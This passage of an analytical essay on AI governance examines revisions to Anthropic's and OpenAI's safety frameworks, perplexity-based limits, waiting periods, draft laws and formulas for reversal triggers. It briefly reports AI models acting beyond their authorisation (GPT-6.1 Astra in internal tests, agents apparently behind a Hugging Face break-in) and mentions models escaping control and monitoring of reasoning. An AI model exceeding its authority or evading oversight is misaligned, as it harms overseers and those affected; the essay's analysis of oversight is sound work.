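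The most awkward revision came on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it weakened the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, Anthropic had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders.

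Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting unrestricted answers, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft of the weights, which few employees could carry out anyway. The argument may well be correct, but nobody can reverse a theft, while a company can often patch a hole in its filters. Anthropic also made the argument just as the stricter rule was about to apply, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have changed the rule if complying had been easy.

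### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. It now publishes one list of safeguards that it plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do, and a more ambitious list that it thinks the whole industry should adopt but says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

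Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving what it calls a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

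Neither promise applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is. This seems the most likely case. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which summarises an essay by Dario Amodei on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports him as saying that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

It is also hard to say when a model becomes highly capable. Anthropic's definition is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing the research. For example, if models normally gained the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, an 81-fold gain in one year would count, because that is two years' progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that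 the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The July revision considers a case in which AI tools make research much faster but something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down, so that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the steady trend might well continue. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, as Freedom Bunker also reports, but that doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, and Google already has early-warning alerts of roughly this kind.

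The additions in version 3.0 were mostly disclosure requirements. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as firm commitments. Every three to six months it must also publish a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and why it thinks their benefits justify the risk. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. They can publish their disagreements but can't stop a model's release.

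### What went wrong with the thresholds

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, which concern different parts of a threshold.

The *indicator* was too slow to keep up with new models. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model can help an amateur complete the laboratory work. Anthropic therefore supported a large laboratory trial, though such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

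A late result can still be useful if it shows that last year's model helped people make something dangerous, because this year's almost certainly would too. But if last year's model didn't help, the company learns much less about the one it is about to release. A company could deal with this by holding each new model back until its own trial finishes, but that would mean a long delay every time.

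The value Anthropic set for its threshold on ordinary chemical and biological weapons was too vague. The threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such a weapon. Several models came close to one of Anthropic's thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. It says it applied the safeguards anyway.

So the trigger worked inside the company despite its vagueness, which did more damage outside. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but "we aren't sure" was weak evidence to show them. Similarly, students in the threshold experiments cooperated when they knew where the danger began and mostly failed to when they didn't.

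The last failure was in the commitment itself. Anthropic met ASL-3 alone at reasonable cost, but it thinks one company may be unable to provide the safeguards for more dangerous models. It cites the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

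A critic might reply that Anthropic could always have kept the commitment, because it had promised to stop unless it had adequate safeguards. If the safeguards can't be built, it can stop. That would be extremely expensive, and Anthropic thinks it might even be harmful if others carried on. But then the disagreement is about whether it helps for one company to stop alone, which better tests wouldn't resolve.

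### Promises that their author can rewrite

The obvious objection is that a promise means little if whoever made it can change it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Kydland and Prescott would presumably have agreed, since a rule is supposed to help precisely when its author wants to get out of it.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after writing his 2024 article, answered this complaint in *responsible scaling policy v3*, speaking for himself, not the company. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens, but said this was never the case.

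This is a fair defence against the accusation that Anthropic broke its word. It doesn't do much against the complaint itself, because accepting it means accepting that the policy could never have held the company to a decision it had come to regret. It is also easy to see why people thought the policy was binding, since Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy certain models in its opening paragraph.

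Karnofsky's test, whether a company revises its framework often, doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can revise a policy to fix its mistakes or to avoid its requirements. Anthropic has revised its framework often, with nine versions in under three years. Since 2023 it has added thresholds and given outsiders more to read, but its promises about what it will do when a model reaches a threshold have mostly become weaker.

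Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy, but only through a set procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect. In principle, the public could learn that a limit had been loosened as late as the day a model would have crossed it.

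Requiring 90 days' notice before loosening a rule would fix much of this. The security change of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect in mid-August, so Anthropic would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the stricter standard or wait. It could still have changed its mind about insiders, but not in time to benefit with that model. An emergency exception might be necessary, but someone outside the company would need to decide what counted as an emergency.

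### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

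The idea is reasonable up to a point, because OpenAI prevents fewer attacks by protecting its own model if anybody can plan one with a rival's unprotected model. But "stronger than the rival's" may require very little if the rival is careless. If every company has a similar clause, all their safeguards could end up only slightly stronger than the worst company's. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI also judges whether the condition holds.

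OpenAI's clause has a better default than Anthropic's promises about competitors. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless it can confirm that a rival has behaved badly, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it can show that its rivals are far behind or behaving well. Because companies keep their security arrangements secret, OpenAI and Anthropic will often be unable to establish these things, which would leave OpenAI's safeguards in place but not commit Anthropic to a delay.

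Under the clause, one company's irreversible release could permanently loosen the limits at others. If a company publishes the weights of a model that OpenAI would class as High, and someone strips out the model's safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in response. Because nobody can recall the weights, OpenAI would never have a clear reason to raise those requirements again.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

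In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the Critical level for hacking, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a closely related model.

OpenAI at least partly followed a written threshold when it restricted Astra. Under its April 2025 framework, a model is Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, it paused Astra work that lacked stronger controls, which fits this rule. When it began releasing the model on 3 September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

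OpenAI could not tell from the threshold whether these restrictions were enough. In April 2025 it had not yet specified its Critical safeguards, much as Anthropic had left ASL-4 blank. Both companies had found it much easier to define thresholds than to decide what safeguards crossing them should require. If OpenAI's Critical safeguards were still unwritten in August 2026, the company had less than four weeks to work them out, with a finished product awaiting release.

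Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model sometimes did things it wasn't authorised to do.

This looks like judgement, because GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its behaviour, and the framework's capability levels concern abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. OpenAI counts reliable obedience to instructions among the possible safeguards for a dangerous model, so a written rule may have played some part. But OpenAI hasn't published a numerical limit on how often a model may exceed its authority before the company holds it back.

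OpenAI released the model that had crossed its most serious written threshold and held back one for which it had no published threshold. The two decisions may be consistent, because a company can restrict who uses a model for hacking, but restrictions don't solve the problem of a model that ignores them. Still, an outsider who knew only the written limits would have had trouble predicting either decision.

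OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra does not show that judgement works better than rules. It came only weeks after the reports on the Hugging Face break-in, when another accident would have been especially embarrassing. The same people might judge differently after a quiet year. Nobody outside the company knows what result the model needed, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether a later version has met the standard or OpenAI has lowered it.

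### Perplexity as a common limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers across the industry should compare models by how well they predict text and computer code (Pachocki, 2026).

A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its average loss over *N* tokens is

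*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. OpenAI mostly reports *L*, the log-perplexity. Suppose the model gives the correct token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 in a three-token text. Then *L* is about 0.92 and the perplexity is about 2.5. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly between two and a half options. Lower is better.

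The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* report the scores Pachocki gave for OpenAI's models. The middle column below assumes he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
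| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Models began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | More such abilities, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The industry would then agree on a further limit, and so on.

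Using perplexity as an indicator solves the problem that Anthropic had with laboratory trials, because a developer can measure it cheaply while still training the model. It may also be a better measure than computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commentator from METR, which tests AI models. The commentator isn't sure that perplexity is exactly right but prefers it to computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

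But scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which other companies don't have. A comparison would need a shared set of texts, which somebody would have to keep secret so that no company trained on it. Companies also split text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens are 10% longer, a model that predicts equally well per character will have a loss of about 0.84 per token instead of 0.76. That difference is as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Measuring loss per character corrects for token length, but not for differences in training data. Microsoft's AI chief also objected that the labs' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and researchers at Google DeepMind noted that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

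Pachocki himself notes a weakness that matters more for safety, which is that letting a model reason in steps makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company that had agreed to stop at 0.70 could keep its underlying model at 0.71 and improve everything else about it, and the limit would probably encourage companies to do so. Measuring perplexity also wouldn't have revealed the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra, since how well a model predicts text has no obvious connection with whether it stays within its authority.

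Choosing the value is the hardest part. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. This could be a reason to stop above 0.70, because nobody has experience below that score. He also thinks AI-assisted research could produce many rapid advances in training as soon as 2027. If so, a limit would need plenty of lead time, but PYMNTS notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

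### Limits that evolve

Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in an essay for the company. They proposed a cap on how far AI may surpass people, and the cap would change over time. They call perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other tests. Before passing the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

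In a short commentary with the same title as the essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is nearly true of the proposal as it stands, because Altman and Brockman give no value at which anyone would have to stop. But limits can evolve without being meaningless if everyone knows beforehand what will change them. For example, the mammography hospital can lower its trigger from eleven readers to eight once its neighbours have signed an agreement to lend three.

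Altman and Brockman come closest to this when they make monitoring the condition for going further. They also say that limits can change as confidence in safety techniques grows, which is a much less definite condition. A company that is falling behind its competitors may become confident too easily. They accept that interpreting any shared standard will take some judgement, but they don't say who should make it.

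### Amodei's waiting periods

Amodei published his own proposal on the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with risk assessments, compulsory testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI.

The most definite part would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build a more capable one. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the wait. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

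A waiting period avoids several of the problems that Anthropic had with capability thresholds. Anyone with access to the company's records can check how long it waited, without having to agree on whether a model could "significantly help" a terrorist. People still have to decide which models advance the frontier, and the wait has option value only if researchers can use it to learn something. Ninety days is enough for a lot of testing but probably not for a long laboratory trial.

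Anthropic's experimental wait lasts only 14 days and exempts safety work. In July, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic might discover a similar problem within the 14 days, but staff would then have less than a week to decide how to respond.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. The proposed legal minimum would raise the total to 360 to 540 days, a more serious delay, though the effective delay would be shorter if companies could do other work in the meantime.

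Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run from November to January, a pause of sorts, isn't part of this rule, and the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't seem to have required it either. In February, Anthropic had given up its written promise to pause, and in April it added a reminder that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't oblige it to. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

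### Who would decide and who would check

Outsiders can't check either the 14-day wait or the postponement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a software developer's site, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see when it starts. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the wait. The post gives one reason to believe the postponement, which is that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could cause it legal trouble.

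Amodei's proposed law would leave more of the decisions to people outside the companies. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The law would also allow the training or use of a model to be blocked if its capabilities had passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety. In the accounts published so far, Amodei doesn't give numbers for those limits.

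An earlier draft bill from Anthropic was more specific. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

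| Proposal | Value | Who decides | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's common limits | None yet | Developers, by agreement | Nobody named; OpenAI publishes its own scores |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Anthropic | Anthropic, and perhaps the evaluators it lets in |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days' wait; other limits not yet set | Congress, with an agency able to extend the wait | Government agencies or licensed testers, and evaluators inside companies |
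| Anthropic's draft bill | Risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 deaths or serious injuries | A federal judge, at the request of the Department of Commerce | Outside evaluators registered with the department |

The draft bill's firm-looking numbers have the same problem as Anthropic's old capability thresholds. Someone has to forecast how many people a model might kill before it has killed anyone, and the company's lawyers would presumably dispute the forecast. Going to court also adds delay. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, and the department would then have to go to a judge. That might be fast enough to stop a release weeks away, but not an agent that had already escaped.

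Not everyone wants officials to have this power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written at length about making AI trustworthy without addressing how to make the regulator trustworthy, Freedom Bunker reports. That is a legitimate worry about anyone who makes these decisions, but so far the alternative has been companies deciding for themselves. Others think the plan is far too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would be a red line that better safeguards would not move, but someone would still have to decide which systems had crossed it.

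Most of these plans depend on outsiders being able to see what companies are doing. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits but doubts they would be effective, since a company could satisfy the wording of a reporting rule without being candid. He also says the labs have given evaluators some access, but less than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see which models the research staff are using can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping to its 14 days.

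## A fixed formula with local numbers

The mammography hospital and its two neighbours needed triggers of eleven, eight and seventeen readers, but they could all have used the same formula. Each hospital takes the number of readers it needs to screen without the AI, adds those it will lose before recruits arrive, and subtracts those it could borrow. A regulator could write this formula into a rule once and let every hospital enter its own numbers before deployment starts.

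### An aircraft's decision speed

Aviation has used a rule of this kind since 1957. As a jet accelerates for take-off, it reaches a speed, called V1, after which the pilot can no longer count on stopping before the end of the runway. *Abbreviations and symbols*, in the online edition of American federal regulations (eCFR), defines V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop, such as braking. Many official bodies call V1 the "decision speed", as the Flight Safety Foundation points out, but a pilot who is going to stop must decide to do so before reaching it.

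V1 differs from one take-off to the next. *Improved Standards for Determining Rejected Takeoff and Landing Performance* (1998), a rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists aircraft weight, flap setting, runway length, air temperature and airport altitude among the factors that affect V1. Airlines find V1 using flight-manual charts, which the manufacturer bases on flight tests.

The runway has to be long enough for the aircraft to accelerate to V1 and then stop. It also has to be long enough for an aircraft that loses an engine just before V1 to continue the takeoff and reach a height of 35 feet by the end. A lower V1 makes stopping easier and continuing harder. If no speed allows both, the airline has to make the aircraft lighter, usually by leaving passengers or cargo behind.

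The rules allow for lead time in two places. Section 25.107 (FAA, 2013) requires V1 to allow for the speed an aircraft gains in tests between an engine failure and the pilot's first action. Section 25.109, *Accelerate-stop distance* (FAA, 2012), then adds the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds at V1 (about 150 metres at 150 knots), because pilots in ordinary service vary in how quickly they act.

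In 1978 the FAA made its take-off rule stricter for new aircraft designs by assuming that the aircraft kept accelerating for two seconds after V1, whether the runway was wet or dry. The FAA later called this a "broad brush approach". In 1998 it shortened the margin and added separate allowances for wet runways and worn brakes, and it judged the new rules less restrictive overall and just as safe. The FAA was also under commercial pressure, because older designs were exempt from the 1978 rule and could carry more, which a European manufacturer called unfair. Still, the example suggests that a formula with more local inputs can be less strict for most users and stricter where the risk is higher.

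The comparison with AI fails after the threshold. The aviation rule ensures that an aircraft can safely stop before V1 and safely fly after it. A hospital past its point of no return has to carry on with the AI, even though nobody has checked that this is safe. Keeping a contract with a second supplier could give the hospital some of that protection.

### The formula for a growing deployment

The hospitals' calculation works when the indicator changes by a steady amount, such as one reader every three months. A new AI system may spread by a steady percentage instead, so each month's increase is bigger than the last.

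Take an insurer that uses AI to settle claims (the insurer and its numbers are invented). Its indicator is the share of claims that the AI handles with no person able to take over. If the share is *x* today and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it will be

*x* × 2^(*t*/*D*)

Reversing the deployment takes *L* months, and the share keeps growing until the reversal is complete. If the insurer starts when the share is *T*, it finishes when the share is *T* × 2^(*L*/*D*). That must not be higher than *N*, the point of no return, so the latest safe trigger is

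*T* = *N* × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

Say *N* is 80%, because beyond that too few experienced people remain to handle the claims or train others. If the share doubles every 12 months and a reversal takes 6, the trigger is about 57%. If the share doubles every 4 months and a reversal takes 12, the trigger is 10%. An insurer that started at 2% would reach it in a little over nine months, and by then the system would probably look very successful.

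Shortening the lead time raises the trigger, as the table shows.

| Lead time | Trigger if the share doubles every 12 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 40% | 10% |
| 6 months | 57% | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% | 48% |
| 1 month | 76% | 67% |

Cutting the lead time by one doubling time doubles the trigger. So an insurer that keeps a list of former staff willing to return, or trains people before it needs them, can safely use more AI. It pays to keep this option open while nothing is wrong, but it benefits from the higher trigger immediately. A flat limit of 40% for every insurer would remove that incentive.

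The insurer can also slow the growth. With a lead time of 12 months, lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to 12 raises the trigger from 10% to 40%. If the insurer can freeze new uses of the AI as soon as it decides to reverse, only the time before the freeze counts as *L*, provided trained staff don't keep leaving in the meantime.

Nobody will know *N* exactly, so the formula needs a margin *m*:

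*T* = (1 − *m*) × *N* × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

If the insurer's best guess is 80% but the truth could be as low as 60%, it should set *m* at 25%. The triggers then fall from 57% to 42% and from 10% to 7.5%.

Mistakes about the lead time can matter more than mistakes about *N*. If a reversal takes 50% longer than planned, the slow-growing insurer should have acted at 48% instead of 57%, and the fast-growing one at 3.5% instead of 10%. An insurer whose AI is spreading quickly should therefore worry first about how long a reversal would take.

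### The Systemic Irreversibility Baseline

The formula needs an indicator that people can count. Without one, a fixed method might still sort cases into categories. The preprint *Beyond Remediation* (Duseja, 2026) proposes such a method, the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. Duseja calls a harm "effectively irreversible" if nobody can restore what it damaged to "functional equivalence" within a time frame relevant to governments.

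A harm crosses the Baseline if it meets three conditions:

- nobody can get the affected system working as well as it did before;
- the harm changes whom people trust, or the standing of institutions, across many decisions;
- it spreads through networks faster than any central body can correct it.

The answers decide how the law should treat the harm.

| Harm | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A product causes harm that someone can repair | Ordinary remedies, such as fines and corrections |
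| A product causes irreversible harm in a limited area | Strict liability, under which the company pays even if it was careful |
| A product causes irreversible harm across a whole system | Design requirements before deployment |
| The AI does its intended job and displaces workers | Economic policy, such as retraining |

A fabricated accusation that ruins one teacher's career would presumably fall under strict liability, but a system that spread thousands of them might need design requirements. Duseja suggests four: human oversight that others can trace, uncertainty thresholds that auditors can check, interfaces that slow users down, and records of where content came from.

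The Baseline could help a regulator decide which deployments need a reversal trigger, and it reserves the most burdensome requirements for the worst harms. It isn't a trigger itself, because it has no value at which anybody must stop.

The Baseline fits misinformation much better than it fits the slow loss of skill, as the mammography hospital shows. The radiologists lose their jobs because the AI works as intended, so that harm belongs to economic policy. If the AI later misses a tumour, the harm to that patient falls under strict liability. If every hospital in the country has dismissed its radiologists, the country may be unable to screen without AI for years. But this harm doesn't spread through networks as misinformation does, so it might fail the third condition and never trigger the design requirements.

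### Whether people would classify harms alike

The Baseline includes a coding rubric meant to let different evaluators reach the same classification. Attempts to classify other AI harms are the best evidence of whether evaluators would agree.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 reported incidents involving AI and children. Two researchers coded them independently, and Jiao and colleagues checked their agreement on 150, using statistics on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was 0.73 on the category of harm, 0.67 on what had gone wrong, and 0.58 on whether to flag a plausible worst case. By convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80. The coders agreed least where the boundaries between categories are contested, such as the line between improper and malicious use.

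If half of all cases deserved a flag, a score of 0.58 would mean two people disagreed on about one case in five. The Baseline requires three judgements. If two people disagreed that often on each one, independently of the others, they would agree on all three in only about half of cases. They would sometimes still reach the same legal treatment, because a harm that fails any one condition doesn't cross the Baseline.

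People can agree more closely when the categories are narrow. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers refined their rulebook on a pilot set, then sorted failures of AI services into four technical causes. When they relabelled 31 incidents as a check, their agreement score was 0.89. But a server crash leaves logs, unlike a loss of public trust. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a scheme for AI security incidents and found an average agreement of 0.71, with the most disagreement over how to classify harm.

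Applying the Baseline is even harder because it is meant to prevent harm, so evaluators often have to classify something that hasn't happened yet. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged imagined harms from AI applications, with three raters for each harm. Their agreement was 0.14 on how likely a harm was and 0.09 on how severe it would be, which is barely better than chance. They had only a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so a proper rubric would probably improve agreement, but the improvement would have to be large.

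Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, call harms to society perhaps the hardest incidents to analyse and compare. They also describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care. Nobody can say precisely when the harm began. It is also hard to say whether it has ended, which someone would need to know before deciding whether it was reversible. Official definitions of an AI incident also disagree on whether harm that hasn't yet happened counts, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

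The closest comparison is the reversibility scale in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts the actions available to AI agents into five classes, from R0, for actions that only read information, to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings and agreed with 75. He thought 67 should be stricter and six looser. This wasn't an independent test, since he co-wrote the paper and an AI proposed most of his ratings. The differences are still informative, because some of them came from questions about whether to count people who might have seen a change before anyone reversed it, and about who would be able to reverse it.

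These are mostly questions about where the affected system begins and ends, and a rubric can settle some of them beforehand. "Could this hospital screen without the AI within twelve months, using staff it employs now?" is much easier to answer consistently than a question about functional equivalence. A regulator would have to write a set of such questions for each kind of deployment, which would make the Baseline less general than it looks.

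### When nobody knows the point of no return

An airline can measure a runway, but the insurer's 80% is a guess, and if the guess is bad, the formula still produces a trigger that looks precise. Published limits are little help. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that current definitions of intolerable AI risk are largely qualitative or based on what a model can do.

Sometimes the guess at *N* doesn't affect the decision. If *N* could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, the slow-growing insurer's trigger lies between 42% and 64%. At a share of 20% the insurer can carry on, and at 70% it should already have acted, whichever value of *N* is right. It is uncertain only if its share is between 42% and 64%. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes a check of this sort, in which the deployer moves a threshold and sees whether the decision changes. Alsayed founded an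 AI assurance firm, but anyone can do this simple check without hiring such a firm.

To narrow that range, the insurer could rehearse a rollback by switching off the AI in one office for a week while the share is 30%. If the staff cope, the office can probably survive at least a short outage at that level. If they can't, *N* is lower than anyone thought. The exercise would also let the insurer measure part of the lead time.

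Rehearsals reveal problems that people would miss on paper. Waghmare and Sufi tested some of the documented ways to undo an agent's work. The standard way to reverse a commit (a saved set of changes) in the version-control system Git worked in ordinary cases, but failed to restore everything when the agent had been in the middle of merging two versions. In another test, putting back a saved copy of a file restored the original text but deleted what a colleague had written since.

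A rehearsal should happen under bad conditions. The FAA requires manufacturers to test a maximum-energy stop with brakes that have no more than 10% of their permitted wear left. Similarly, the insurer would rehearse in the week after a storm, when claims are high, without temporary staff. Even that would be easier than a real reversal, because staff who will work overtime for a week won't keep it up for a year.

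A rehearsal can add a lot of work. In the Swedish screening trial, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, so going back to unaided reading would increase the work by nearly 80% for as long as the rehearsal lasted. The mammography hospital could at least avoid missing extra cancers by running the AI on the same scans afterwards.

No country can switch off AI for a week to find out how much disinformation its democracy can survive, so the formula is of little use for limits of that kind until someone finds a better way to estimate *N*.

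### Flattering and mistaken inputs

The insurer supplies its own numbers, and it earns more if the trigger is high. Suppose its share really doubles every 4 months and a reversal takes 12 months, so the trigger should be 10%. If the insurer instead reports a doubling time of 6 months and a reversal time of 9 months, the trigger rises to 28%. Neither reported figure looks outrageous. But when the share reaches 28%, the insurer will be only 6 months from the point of no return, and a reversal will take 12.

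Airlines face a similar temptation, because they lose revenue when they have to make an aircraft lighter. Regulators responded partly by discounting favourable inputs. A headwind shortens a take-off, but the FAA lets manufacturers count at most half of it in their take-off data. They must count at least one and a half times the strength of a tailwind, which lengthens a take-off. On a dry runway, they get no credit for reverse thrust, which uses the engines to slow the aircraft.

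A health regulator could copy this. The hospital with helpful neighbours planned to act at eight readers, because it could borrow three and recruits would take nine months to arrive. If the regulator counted only half of the promised readers, and one and a half times the recruitment time, the trigger would be

8 + 13.5/3 − 1.5 = 11

But the hospital acts nine months too early if the neighbours would have kept their promise and the recruits would have come on time.

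Common minimum values work similarly. A regulator might bar anyone who hasn't rehearsed a rollback from claiming a lead time under six months. An insurer that hasn't done so but could really roll back in four months, with a share that doubles every twelve, would then have a trigger of 57% instead of 63%. The lower trigger seems reasonable because the regulator then doesn't have to trust everybody's estimates, and the insurer can avoid it by holding the rehearsal.

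People also make honest mistakes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* found 31 accidents and incidents between 1989 and mid-2009 in which crews calculated or entered the wrong take-off figures. In one of them, a cargo flight leaving Canada in 2004, someone entered the wrong weight. The aircraft struggled to take off and hit an embankment, and RNZ reported that all seven crew members died. In several other cases, according to SKYbrary's *Use of Erroneous Parameters at Takeoff*, crews entered the aircraft's weight without fuel instead of its take-off weight. Some flight computers accepted values that were inconsistent or outside the aircraft's limits.

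The formula was sound in these cases, and the pilots had strong reasons to want the right answer. RNZ notes that such errors make up only a small share of aircraft incidents. But crews enter these figures constantly and are practised at it, whereas a hospital would calculate its trigger perhaps once a year, and the person doing it may never have done it before. The ATSB advises airlines to list every error someone could make and test whether their procedures would prevent or catch it. A regulator could do some of this for everyone by providing a form that rejects impossible entries, such as a recruitment time shorter than the notice period in a radiologist's contract.

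Outside checks would catch more. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military AI agents, would have national regulators set minimum standards for the method of rating irreversible actions, procurement agencies verify the ratings, and commanders decide how much irreversible action to allow on each mission. This split is sensible, although it leaves the final number to the commander, who most wants the mission to go ahead.

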